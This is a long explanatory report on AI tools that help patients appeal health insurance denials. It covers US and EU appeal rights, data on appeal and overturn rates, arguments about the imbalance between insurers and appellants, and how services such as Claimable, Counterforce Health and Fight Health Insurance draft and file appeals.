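# AI advocates for people appealing automated decisions

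## Appeals against automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely shapes. Banks use software to score loan applications, public agencies use it to check who qualifies for a benefit, and health insurers use it to judge whether a treatment meets their conditions for payment. People who are refused can usually appeal, first to the organisation that made the decision (the decision-maker) and sometimes later to an outside reviewer or a court. People who appeal (appellants) often have no trained help, and one proposed remedy is an AI advocate, an AI system that prepares or even argues the appeal for them.

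How much an advocate could do depends on what an appeal involves, who hears it and what they have the power to change. US health insurance is a useful example because insurers must report some of their denials and appeals to the federal government. The European Union has less data, but its statutes give people rights specifically against automated decisions.

### One refusal, from request to court

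John, who is in his early sixties, had operations on both rotator cuffs (the tendons around the shoulder) a year apart. His insurer paid for all the physical therapy after the first operation but refused to pay for it after the second. He was one of 45 people in the focus groups for *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, which the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, published in June 2026 along with the results of a national survey.

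A case like his begins when the doctor or therapist asks the insurer for prior authorization, the approval many plans require before they cover a treatment, test or drug. Other refusals come after the treatment, when the provider submits a claim. Sally, another participant, called ahead and was told that her plan would cover an ultrasound, but after she had it, she learned that the insurer would not pay.

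Software may process the request first. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that check whether a patient meets the insurer's criteria, recommend an answer and write the accompanying letter. In a 2024 survey of large US insurers, 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. An approval may then go out without human review, but in many plans the law requires a medical professional to review every denial.

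Mello and colleagues doubt that this review is always much of a check. When software has selected and summarised the evidence, the reviewer may start with a view of the right answer. Insurers are also suspected of pressing reviewers to follow the software's recommendation. These are worries more than findings, and Mello and colleagues say that concrete evidence about the tools is scarce. Still, the worries make it harder to tell whether a person made a decision or merely signed it. John never mentions software in his account, but he might not have known if any was used, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell even providers when they have used AI.

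After a denial letter, the next step is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its own decision. The federal rules for employer plans date from 2000, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 extended them to most plans that people buy for themselves. The rules require the appeal to be decided by a person who took no part in the first denial, and who must consult a health professional if the denial rests on a medical judgement. John planned to ask his physical therapist to resubmit the request and "see if they can reword it and make a better case for me." The insurer said he had had enough sessions, and the therapist was still disputing this when John told his story. Of the survey respondents who had challenged a prior authorization denial and received an answer, nearly 80% had waited two weeks or more for it.

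If the insurer stands by its denial, the patient may be able to ask for an external review, in which an independent third party looks at the case and the insurer must accept the result. According to the Commonwealth Fund, federal rules allow this only for denials based on lack of medical necessity. John could therefore request an external review if the insurer thinks more therapy is medically unnecessary, but not if he has used up the fixed number of sessions his plan pays for.

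The last stage is a lawsuit. People with employer coverage generally sue under ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, and judges normally expect them to have finished the internal appeal first. The court often bases its decision on the file the insurer already had, so evidence left out of the internal appeal can be hard to add later.

Software is used mostly at the start, to screen the request and draft the letter. From the denial onward, the rules generally call for a person at each step, though that person may be reading what software prepared.

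### What the law gives, and what it leaves out

The American rights apply whether or not software took part in the decision, and they can lead to an external review whose ruling binds the insurer. Their weakness is that few denials reach external review. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by a US health policy research organisation, lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons that insurers reported for denying in-network claims (those from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer). According to the Commonwealth Fund's account of the rules, nearly all the rest would be ineligible for external review. However, the 5% covers only claims made after treatment. The share is probably higher among prior authorization denials, because prior authorization moves disputes about necessity to before treatment.

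Many people also don't know that the outside reviewer exists. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Overall, 51% were unsure. Several states have gone beyond the federal rules, and some of them limit denials by AI, but state law does not apply to large employers that insure their own staff.

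In the EU, the closest thing to a general right to contest automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human at the organisation intervene, to give their own view, and to contest the outcome. It does not provide an outside reviewer. It also covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* contrasts this limit with the wider reach of the newer AI Act. An insurer that used the American arrangement, where software recommends and a clinician genuinely decides, could fall outside Article 22(3).

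Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, fills part of that gap. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article provides only a right to an explanation and gives nobody the power to change the decision. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

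On the face of the text, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems at issue here. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", not in Chapter III.

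The right to an explanation under Article 86 may be hard to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to the list of uses in Annex III, which anyone can already read. The bank's second argument may be stronger. Under the amended transitional rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this excludes much of the software now in use, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is unclear how courts will read these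 provisions together.

Annex III of the EU AI Act may not cover a private health insurer's refusal to pay for a particular treatment. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the annex covers creditworthiness assessment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A refused loan fits that description, but a refusal to pay for treatment is neither risk assessment nor pricing. *AI Act*, a law firm's briefing (Kowalski, 2026), reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even if humans are involved. But the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task, and the supplier itself decides whether its system qualifies.

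None of these rights includes help with arguing the case. People can state their view under the GDPR, and Article 86 may give them material for an argument, but they still have to write it themselves. In the United States, the closest thing to public help is the Consumer Assistance Program, a state service that informs patients of their rights and helps them resolve disputes with their health plans. The ACA authorised federal grants for these programs, and in the first year the grants helped states recover more than $18 million for patients. The federal funding has since ended, according to the Commonwealth Fund, but programs survive in 31 states and the District of Columbia. Elsewhere, patients depend largely on a doctor or therapist who is willing to help, as John did.

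### How often people appeal, and how often they win

The best US figures cover people who buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace set up under the ACA, and people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. More than half of people in Medicare have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives figures for these plans and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs.

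| | Marketplace plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the data count | In-network claims after treatment | Prior authorization requests | Prior authorization requests |
| Denied | About 85 million of 451 million (19%) | 4.1 million of 52.8 million (7.7%) | 72,029 of 260,986 (27.6%) |
| Share of denials appealed | Under 1% (at least 262,982 appeals) | 11.5% | 6.4% |
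| Overturn rate | About a third | 80.7%, in full or in part | 28.7% |

KFF reports that marketplace insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed, though its printed counts give 63%. Marketplace enrollees filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, equal to about 4% of the internal appeals they had lost. KFF could not calculate how those external appeals ended because the government withholds so many small counts.

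In the Commonwealth Fund's survey of 4,589 privately insured working-age adults, 21% reported that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of those people appealed. This does not necessarily contradict the marketplace figure, which is based on claims rather than people. A patient who has ten denied claims and appeals only the largest counts as a person who appealed, but also adds nine unappealed denials to the insurer's total.

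The unit of counting can't explain the whole gap, however. The marketplace data show roughly one appeal for every 320 denied claims. If half of all patients with denials appealed one claim each, patients with denials would need to average about 160 denied claims each to produce that ratio. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each source counts as a denial. A quarter of the marketplace denial reasons were administrative, a category that includes duplicate claims, late claims and missing information. A billing office can often fix these problems by sending a new claim, and the patient may never hear of it. The survey asked about refusals of care that a doctor had recommended, which people notice and remember. Some respondents may also have counted a phone call or a resubmitted request as an appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with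 their insurance had filed a *formal* appeal, although "a problem" covers much more than a denial.

In the Commonwealth Fund survey, many of the people who did not appeal thought that an appeal would make no difference. Others doubted that they had the right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact. An AI system could quickly tell them whether they had that right and whom to contact. The belief that an appeal would make no difference is a judgement about the odds, which vary a great deal.

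Among survey respondents who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% got the recommended care approved, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third got no approval. Insurers reduced or cancelled what was owed for 33% of those who challenged a denied claim, close to the marketplace overturn rate. Appeals succeed far more often in Medicare Advantage, but the success rate in 2024 ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment and supplies succeeded, compared with 26.3% of those over ambulance transport.

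KFF points out that a high overturn rate has at least two possible explanations. The insurer may have been wrong to refuse the request, or the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. In the second case, an AI advocate would help mainly by finding the missing documents, and persuasive writing would add little. The published totals do not distinguish between the two cases or show how many unappealed denials would also have been overturned.

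## Capability asymmetry and the argument for AI advocates

An insurer decides appeals every working day, while many patients who appeal have never done so before. The insurer also wrote the policy, chose the software and keeps the file. These advantages in information, skill, time and experience make up the capability asymmetry between a decision-maker and an appellant. The argument for AI advocates is that they can now supply much of what appellants lack, and that many wrong refusals would then be overturned.

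### The parts of the asymmetry

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, described this imbalance long before insurers had AI. He distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who make or defend a legal claim only occasionally, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. Galanter called the essay speculative and treated the two types as ends of a scale. A patient with a chronic illness who faces several denials a year, but may have the energy to fight only one, falls somewhere between them.

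Drafting skill is the easiest thing for an AI advocate to supply. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can turn a denial letter and a patient's account into an orderly argument within minutes. Legal and technical knowledge is harder to supply, but much of it, such as the plan's terms, the deadlines and the medical guidelines for a treatment, is public or already available to the patient. An advocate can find and apply this information, provided it does so accurately.

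Galanter noticed that insurers settle routine claims through adjusters, who are experienced but cheaper than lawyers. One-shotters, the people who rarely deal with the courts, may have no equivalent. An AI advocate could play roughly that role for a patient, but it can save only some of the time and money an appeal takes. The patient would still have to request records, wait on the phone and follow up with the doctor. Nathan, who took part in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, asked eight people the same question about his wife's genetic testing and got eight different answers. The insurer agreed to cover part of the test only after her oncologist sent more information.

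A repeat player, such as an insurer, knows which arguments tend to work and can tolerate losing some cases because it cares about its overall result across thousands. A patient with an AI advocate still has only one case, but the advocate's supplier might handle thousands of appeals against the same insurer. If the supplier recorded the results, it could learn which arguments succeed. Patients would then have a repeat player's knowledge, though each would still bear the whole loss if the appeal failed.

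The decision-maker controls most of the information about how a decision was made. US rules for employer health plans let patients request the documents relevant to their claim, and an AI advocate can write that request. But it cannot help someone who never learns of the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that US states using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal.

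An advocate can do almost nothing about the insurer's power to set the rules. The insurer writes the contract, decides what evidence a request must include, and can lobby. Galanter describes a less obvious way to shape the rules, through the courts. A repeat player can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win, while a one-shotter has every reason to take the money because they will probably never be back. Over time the precedents come to favour the repeat player. A good advocate wouldn't change this, since it would usually advise the patient to accept a fair settlement.

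Galanter thought that personal competence made only a marginal difference and that the parties' positions mattered more. If he was right, an AI advocate could make every appellant more competent and still leave most of the asymmetry in place. But Galanter was asking whether litigation could redistribute power across society, and a patient who wants one scan paid for needs much less than that.

### What trained advocates could not find out

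Public defenders, the lawyers US governments pay to represent people who cannot afford one, have the training that most appellants lack. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in public defence, mostly lawyers, about their attempts to challenge software that the government uses to convict people. The software included facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

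Sometimes the defenders did not know that software was involved. Several believed that the police had hidden their use of facial recognition and disclosed only that an eyewitness had picked out the suspect. In other cases the lab report contained a sign that software had been used, but the lawyer could not recognise it. Traditional DNA analysis may give the chance that a random person would match the sample. The newer software compares how likely the evidence is under two accounts of whose DNA is in the mixture. A lawyer who doesn't know the difference can read such a comparison without realising that a program produced it.

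When defenders did know, the records they wanted often did not exist. One asked a software company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another said officers had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. Companies refused to release other material, calling it a trade secret. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, prevented an expert who found a flaw from telling the court without the company's consent.

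When some defenders got close to a real test of the software, the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal. The outcome helped the client, and the defender had a duty to accept it, but the next client's lawyer had to start again with no ruling on whether the software was reliable. This closely resembles the selective settlement that Galanter described.

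An AI advocate could have solved some of these problems by flagging the telltale wording in a DNA report or explaining the statistics to a lawyer who had no expert to call, but it could not have produced a bug report that nobody wrote. Seventeen interviews, all from one side of the courtroom, cannot show how common these problems are. Still, criminal defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer and can ask a judge to order disclosure, while people appealing to an insurer have neither option at that stage. If trained lawyers who can seek court-ordered disclosure still lack information, a patient with a well-written letter probably will too.

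### Why the asymmetry matters

Equality of arms is a principle of fair-trial law that the European Court of Human Rights derives from the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. In *Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), two campaigners had defended themselves against a libel suit by McDonald's because English law gave them no legal aid. The court found the contest unfair.

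The principle requires only enough help for the weaker side to put its case properly, not equal resources. That suits the argument for AI advocates, which could meet this standard even if the insurer remained far better equipped. Article 6 binds European states and concerns courts and similar tribunals, so it does not cover an American insurer reconsidering its own denial, and the principle serves here as a moral comparison rather than a legal rule.

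The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it can effectively contest how it is used. For that, they need a basis for objecting, in the form of reasons they can examine, a channel for raising the objection, and a forum that will hear it properly. Pettit developed these conditions mainly for governments, but he also counts private power as a source of domination.

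An AI advocate helps mostly with the channel for contesting a decision. It cannot supply reasons the decision-maker never gave, or an independent forum where the law provides none. On Pettit's account, people who can appeal only to the insurer that refused them are still in a weak position, however good their letters are.

Both reasons would hold even if most denials were correct. A person with a losing case still has a claim to a fair hearing, and a company that decides well can still dominate people who cannot challenge it. But a drafting tool alone is not enough to address either concern. If the tool gets the facts wrong or nobody reads its letters, the person has not effectively contested the decision.

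### The argument in six premises

The practical argument goes further and predicts that AI advocates will correct wrong decisions. It needs six premises:

1. Many of the denials that nobody appeals are wrong.
2. People fail to appeal mainly because they are outmatched.
3. An AI advocate competently supplies what they lack.
4. It reaches the people who need it and serves their interests.
5. Reviewers respond to the merits that it brings out.
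6. The other side's response does not cancel the gain.

The argument needs all of its premises. If few unappealed denials are wrong, even a perfect advocate has little to correct. If reviewers ignore what appellants write, it doesn't matter how many people the advocate reaches. Most of the premises are also matters of degree, so weak evidence for one may shrink the expected benefit without eliminating it. The first two premises concern conditions before AI advocates are introduced, and there is already a fair amount of data on them.

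### When an appeal is worth filing

An appeal is worth filing if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of winning, and c is the cost of appealing, including the value of the appellant's time. Lowering c would therefore make more appeals worth filing.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $2,000 bill and the patient has a 35% chance of reversing the decision. The appeal would take 20 hours, which the patient values at $40 each, so the cost of appealing, c, is $800. The expected gain is only 0.35 × $2,000 = $700, so the patient is better off giving up. If every patient faces the same numbers, nobody appeals, even though 35% of them would have won.

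If an AI advocate charges $10 and cuts the work to three hours, the cost falls to $130, and the appeal is worth $570 more than it costs. A patient with only a 10% chance of winning should now appeal too, because 0.1 × $2,000 is $200, which is more than the $130 cost. The minimum chance that justifies an appeal, c divided by V, drops from 40% to 6.5%. The lower cost therefore brings in good cases that would not have been filed before, along with many weak ones. The rule ignores the reviewer's time, which the appellant does not pay for.

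Doctors and hospitals also have to weigh the cost of an appeal against the chance of winning. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a 2026 paper on US providers, cites a finding that appeals cost about half of the denied revenue. If that ratio held for each claim, a provider would need a better than even chance of winning for an appeal to be worth its cost.

Some of the burden on patients is unrelated to writing. Oscar, another participant in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, paid for a lab test that his insurer had refused to cover because he feared an unpaid bill might hurt his credit. Others said that providers had threatened to send their bills to collections while the insurer was still deciding. Winning can also become less valuable during the wait if the patient needs the treatment soon. Writing the letter faster helps a little with these problems, but it doesn't make the insurer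 answer sooner.

### Are the unappealed denials wrong?

The p × V rule also shows why overturn rates are a poor guide to premise 1. Suppose there are 100 denials of $2,000 each, with chances of winning spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and patients know their own chances. If an appeal costs $800, the 60 patients with a chance above 40% appeal, and on average 70% of them win. If the cost drops to $130, about 34 more patients appeal, but only 23% of them win, which adds about eight reversals. An estimate that applied the original 70% win rate to the new appeals would be three times too high.

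Real patients can't judge their chances that well, so the selection is probably weaker than in this example. Some people may appeal because they are persistent, whatever the strength of their case. But the problem remains, and it is serious where few people appeal.

In Medicare Advantage, high overturn rates go back at least a decade. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, reviewed 2014 to 2016 in *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). Patients and providers appealed about 1% of denials in those years, and insurers overturned 75% of the appealed denials.

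*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in June 2026, covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Across 19 insurers in June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. Out of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal, upheld one, and never had to reconsider the other 82. The overturn rate alone doesn't show how many of those 82 appeals would have succeeded, so the share of all denials open to reversal could be anywhere from 17%, if none would have succeeded, to 99%, if all would have.

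KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets these figures beside those for two more expensive services:

| Service | Average Medicare payment per stay, 2023 | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | $24,000 | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% |

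The overturn rate falls as the share of appealed denials rises, as selection would predict if the extra appeals were weaker. But the comparison covers only three services, and price could also explain the pattern, since an insurer has more reason to defend a $43,000 refusal than a $16,000 one. KFF raises a third possibility, that a Medicare Advantage insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to grant them regardless of merit to protect its plan's public quality rating. If the insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating.

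Checking a random sample of all denials avoids selection bias, and the HHS Office of Inspector General has done this once on a large scale. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), its staff sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Removing ineligible cases left 430. Coding experts checked each against the coverage rules, and physicians examined the medical records where necessary. A request counted as medically necessary only after a panel of three physicians agreed.

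An estimated 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Among payment denials, where the patient had already received the care, an estimated 18% were for requests that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier use of a drug when it already had them.

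Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 denials on appeal that year. If 13% of the denials were wrong, that is 195,000 wrong denials. Even if every reversal corrected one of them, more than 100,000 were upheld on appeal or never appealed. This calculation is rough, because it applies a one-week estimate from 15 insurers to the whole programme in the previous year, and because insurers corrected some errors without an appeal. Still, it is hard to believe that the existing system catches nearly every wrong denial.

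So premise 1 holds for Medicare Advantage if "many" means tens of thousands a year, but not if it means most. On the evidence in the files, about 87% of the denied requests did not meet the rules, and an advocate that appealed everything would spend most of its effort on them. The true share of wrongful denials could be higher than the remaining 13%, because the physicians saw only the records that insurers had supplied and would have counted a denial as correct if the document that proved the patient's case was missing. An advocate that found the document might win. The share could also be lower, because Medicare's guidance did not make clear when insurers could apply stricter clinical criteria of their own, so some of the 13% may have been lawful. None of this applies directly to marketplace plans, where many denials concern paperwork.

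Software caused some of the payment errors. In one case, a programming error made a physical therapist appear to be outside the insurer's network, and the insurer said the same error might have affected 163 other claims. A successful appeal against such an error would have corrected only one claim.

### Why people do not appeal

Premise 2 is about people's motives, and the best evidence is the reasons they give. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, as reported by the managed-care news outlet AJMC (2026), 43% of people who did not appeal a prior authorization denial doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% were not sure they had the right to appeal, and 32% did not know whom to contact.

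The last two reasons are clearly gaps in knowledge. Some people gave more than one reason, since the percentages add up to more than 100%, so the share who gave at least one of these two could be anywhere from 34% to 66%. The published figures therefore don't show whether lack of knowledge held back a minority or a majority.

A survey about medical bills points more clearly to pessimism. Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024), in *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, surveyed 1,135 US adults, of whom 203 had received a bill in the past year that their household disputed or could not afford. About 61% of those households contacted the billing office. Among those that did not, a small group of 67 people, 86% thought it would not change the bill, 34% felt uncomfortable about calling, 26% lacked the time and only 4% did not know how. Calling a billing office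 is simpler than appealing to an insurer, so the share who do not know how would probably be higher for appeals.

Much of that pessimism may have been mistaken. Of the people who called because they thought the bill contained an error, 74% got it corrected. Selection could explain part of this, because 38% of callers suspected an error, compared with 22% of people who did not call, although the difference was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues also estimated that people without a high school diploma had a 20% chance of calling, compared with more than 60% for every other educational group. Only seven respondents lacked a diploma, so this is weak evidence that the least equipped people give up first.

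Whether people who expect to lose count as outmatched depends partly on the definition. John, whose insurer refused to pay for more physical therapy, suspected that insurers deny first to see who will fight. Someone who gives up for that reason has the writing skill and knows the procedure, but is responding to the insurer's power. Premise 2 is plausible if it includes such people, but doubtful if it means that people would appeal once somebody wrote the letter for them.

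People apply the p × V rule using the chance of success they believe they have. A patient who puts the chance of recovering $2,000 at 5% expects to gain $100 and will not spend $130 on an appeal, even if the real chance is 35%. A credible estimate of the odds would help that patient more than a better draft.

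## What an AI advocate is and how insurance appeal tools work

Several companies and charities now produce an appeal letter within minutes of a patient uploading a denial, and they often claim a success rate of 70% or more. If accurate, that figure could change the mind of someone who expects to lose. But patients also encounter other software after a denial, some of which belongs to the insurer or does little more than fill in a form.

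### What counts as an advocate

Unlike other software, an AI advocate must take the appellant's side and choose at least some of the arguments. It may also file the appeal and answer the insurer by itself. This mainly affects how much work and control the patient keeps.

The organisation that made a decision also provides the explanation of it, such as the one Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires, and nobody has picked out the parts that help the person who lost. A form-filling tool helps that person but doesn't argue their case. For example, ProPublica's *Claim File Helper* produces a letter asking the insurer for the notes and documents behind a denial. That file could help the patient more than a polished draft of an appeal, but the patient still has to build a case from it.

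Whether a product counts as an AI advocate depends partly on how people use it. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't take a side when a patient asks it to explain a denial letter. If the patient asks it to write the appeal, it selects arguments for the patient and acts as an advocate during that conversation.

With a drafting tool for lawyers or doctors, the professional decides what goes into the document and is responsible for it. Fight Paperwork, which is sold to medical practices, is one such tool. The distinction weakens if a busy clinic signs every draft unread, because the software has then chosen the arguments. Insurers' reviewers are likewise suspected of approving denials prepared by software without reading them.

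A human representative can pass all three tests, and the patient can also ask that person what went wrong. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay for advertising its software as a substitute for a lawyer.

Avery, the assistant that UnitedHealthcare (2026) introduced in March, is a harder case. It answers members' questions about coverage and claims. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare rolls out AI assistant to simplify care navigation* lists checking a claim's status and explaining benefit statements among its tasks, but does not list appeals. Avery can also transfer a member to a "live advocate", who works for the insurer. If Avery did draft appeals, it could be good at fixing a wrong billing code, because the insurer and the member both want the error gone. But in a dispute over whether the insurer must pay for an expensive drug, it would belong to the member's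 opponent. UnitedHealthcare's staff can also see a member's case history through Avery, so a patient who told it about a weak point in their appeal might be telling the insurer.

Sheer Health is a company that deals with insurers directly on behalf of patients. Vollers (2025) reports in *AI vs. AI* that it uses both AI and people to answer questions. When an insurer kept refusing to cover back surgery for Mathew Evins, a marketing executive, Sheer went through his policy, filed an urgent appeal and worked with his doctor, according to CBS News' *Fighting for health care claim approvals*. It is hard to tell how much of this the software did, and Sheer may be closer to a human representative that uses AI than to an AI advocate.

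### From denial letter to appeal

Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) opens with Bryan Kopsick, a 30-year-old golf caddy with Crohn's disease who had received the drug Remicade every eight weeks since he was 12. When his insurance changed to UnitedHealthcare on 1 January 2026, the new insurer wanted him to try cheaper drugs first, a requirement known as step therapy. Warris Bokhari, a British doctor, founded the startup, Claimable, in 2023.

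A specialised tool starts by finding the reason for the denial, because that determines what the appeal has to prove. A patient appealing a step therapy denial needs to show that the cheaper drugs have already failed or would be unsuitable, an argument that would be useless if the denial were for missing paperwork. Quartz reports that Fight Health Insurance, a free tool built by the software engineer Holden Karau, identifies the refused procedure and the insurer's reason, then asks the user to correct any mistakes. Claimable asks for a photo of the denial and checks that the condition is one it handles and that the denial is less than 180 days old.

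The next step is to find the plan's terms. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, asks for the denial letter and the plan details, and its software searches for terms that support coverage. Fight Health Insurance accepts plan documents but can work without them. A letter written without the plan can still include a medical argument for the treatment, but it is difficult to show that the contract covers it.

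The tool then needs medical evidence and, ideally, past rulings. Karau found a good source of rulings in California, where the state publishes the decisions of independent medical reviewers, with the diagnosis, the treatment and the reasoning. *Fight Health Insurance* (Weissmann, 2024) describes how an early version of the tool justified treatments by citing a "llama llama virus", and how Karau trained a better model on thousands of these decisions. A ruling about one patient generally doesn't bind an insurer in another patient's case, but it shows which reasons have persuaded a reviewer.

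Claimable restricts its software to a selected collection of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals, which limits what the tool can handle. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, the company covered 28 conditions and 90 treatments in April 2026. Adding a condition now takes days instead of months.

Both companies also hope to learn from experience. Veigulis, Claimable's chief AI officer, says in *Revealed* that the software picks up patterns from successful appeals. Karau told Managed Healthcare Executive that AI could infer the unofficial guidance insurers follow alongside their written policies. But neither company has shown how much its results improve as it handles more cases.

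Drafting is the quickest step. Claimable combines the patient's story with clinical evidence and legal points, including a demand that the insurer give details of its decision. Fight Health Insurance produces several drafts and lets the user choose, which may be hard for someone who has never read an appeal.

Someone then has to check the draft. Veigulis says that AI alone writes Claimable's appeals and that other models review them for errors. The patient can mark anything that looks wrong, and staff can step in. Veigulis also reassures patients that they don't need to be experts, which seems fair for the legal citations. But if a patient stopped a drug because of a rash and no document mentions it, a reviewing model cannot detect the omission, so the patient or the doctor has to catch it.

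The doctor may also matter as a source of evidence. Patient Advocate Foundation's *Appeals Guide 2025*, written for people appealing without AI, tells them to collect their medical records, supporting research and a letter of medical necessity, in which the doctor explains why this treatment is the best option. Claimable treats a doctor's statement as optional. When Nathan was trying to get his wife's genetic test covered, information from her oncologist persuaded the insurer, and redrafting the appeal would not have supplied it.

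Claimable faxes and mails the finished appeal itself. It requests a decision within 72 hours if waiting could harm the patient. Otherwise, it expects one within 30 days for care the patient has not yet received and 60 days for care already received. Triage Cancer, a charity, offers the Triage Health Appeals Navigator, a version of Counterforce's tool. Patients who use it download the letter and submit it themselves.

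If the insurer refuses again, Counterforce's case managers can help the patient request an external review, contact state legislators or take the story to the media, according to HealthWell Foundation's *When Insurance Companies Say "No"* (2026). Unlike an external reviewer, a legislator or journalist can only put pressure on the insurer, but sometimes that is enough. Bean's *A third player enters the AI arms race*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a denial that an insurer reversed within a day. Claimable had sent the case to the patient's senator and governor, the insurer's chief executive and Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor in Claimable. Cuban emailed the head of the patient's employer and posted about the case on LinkedIn.

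PYMNTS also reports a one-day reversal for a man who had taken his drug for 18 years, which fits Kopsick's history. If these accounts all describe the same case, it is weak evidence of how well the software writes, because a billionaire also emailed the patient's employer, which few patients can expect.

### Four services compared

| | Claimable | Counterforce Health | Fight Health Insurance | Sheer Health |
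|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 28 conditions, 90 treatments | Denials in general | Denials and prior authorization requests | Denials, medical bills and out-of-network claims |
| Price to the patient | $50 per appeal | Free | Free, plus $5 to send a fax | Questions free; disputes $40 a month or a percentage of money recovered |
| Human involvement | Staff help if there is a problem | Optional case manager | Patient picks and edits a draft | Staff work alongside the AI |
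| Who files | Claimable | Usually the patient | Patient by post, or the website by fax | Sheer Health |

The two free services leave more of the work to the patient. That may matter more than the price for somebody who is ill, or who has no printer or fax machine. Counterforce has tried to reduce this problem in rural North Carolina by driving a truck to churches and community centres, equipped with a laptop, satellite internet, a scanner and a fax machine. It was also developing an AI voice system to phone insurers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, which would bring it closer to an advocate that acts on its own.

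The type of fee affects which denials are worth appealing. If an appeal costs $50, the patient whose insurer refused a $112 walker would need a 45% chance of winning to cover the fee. For Kopsick's drug, which costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, the fee hardly matters. A percentage fee costs nothing if the appeal fails, so it suits people disputing a bill they have already paid. It does not work for a patient seeking approval for future care, because a successful appeal produces no refund to share.

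### Patients who use a general chatbot

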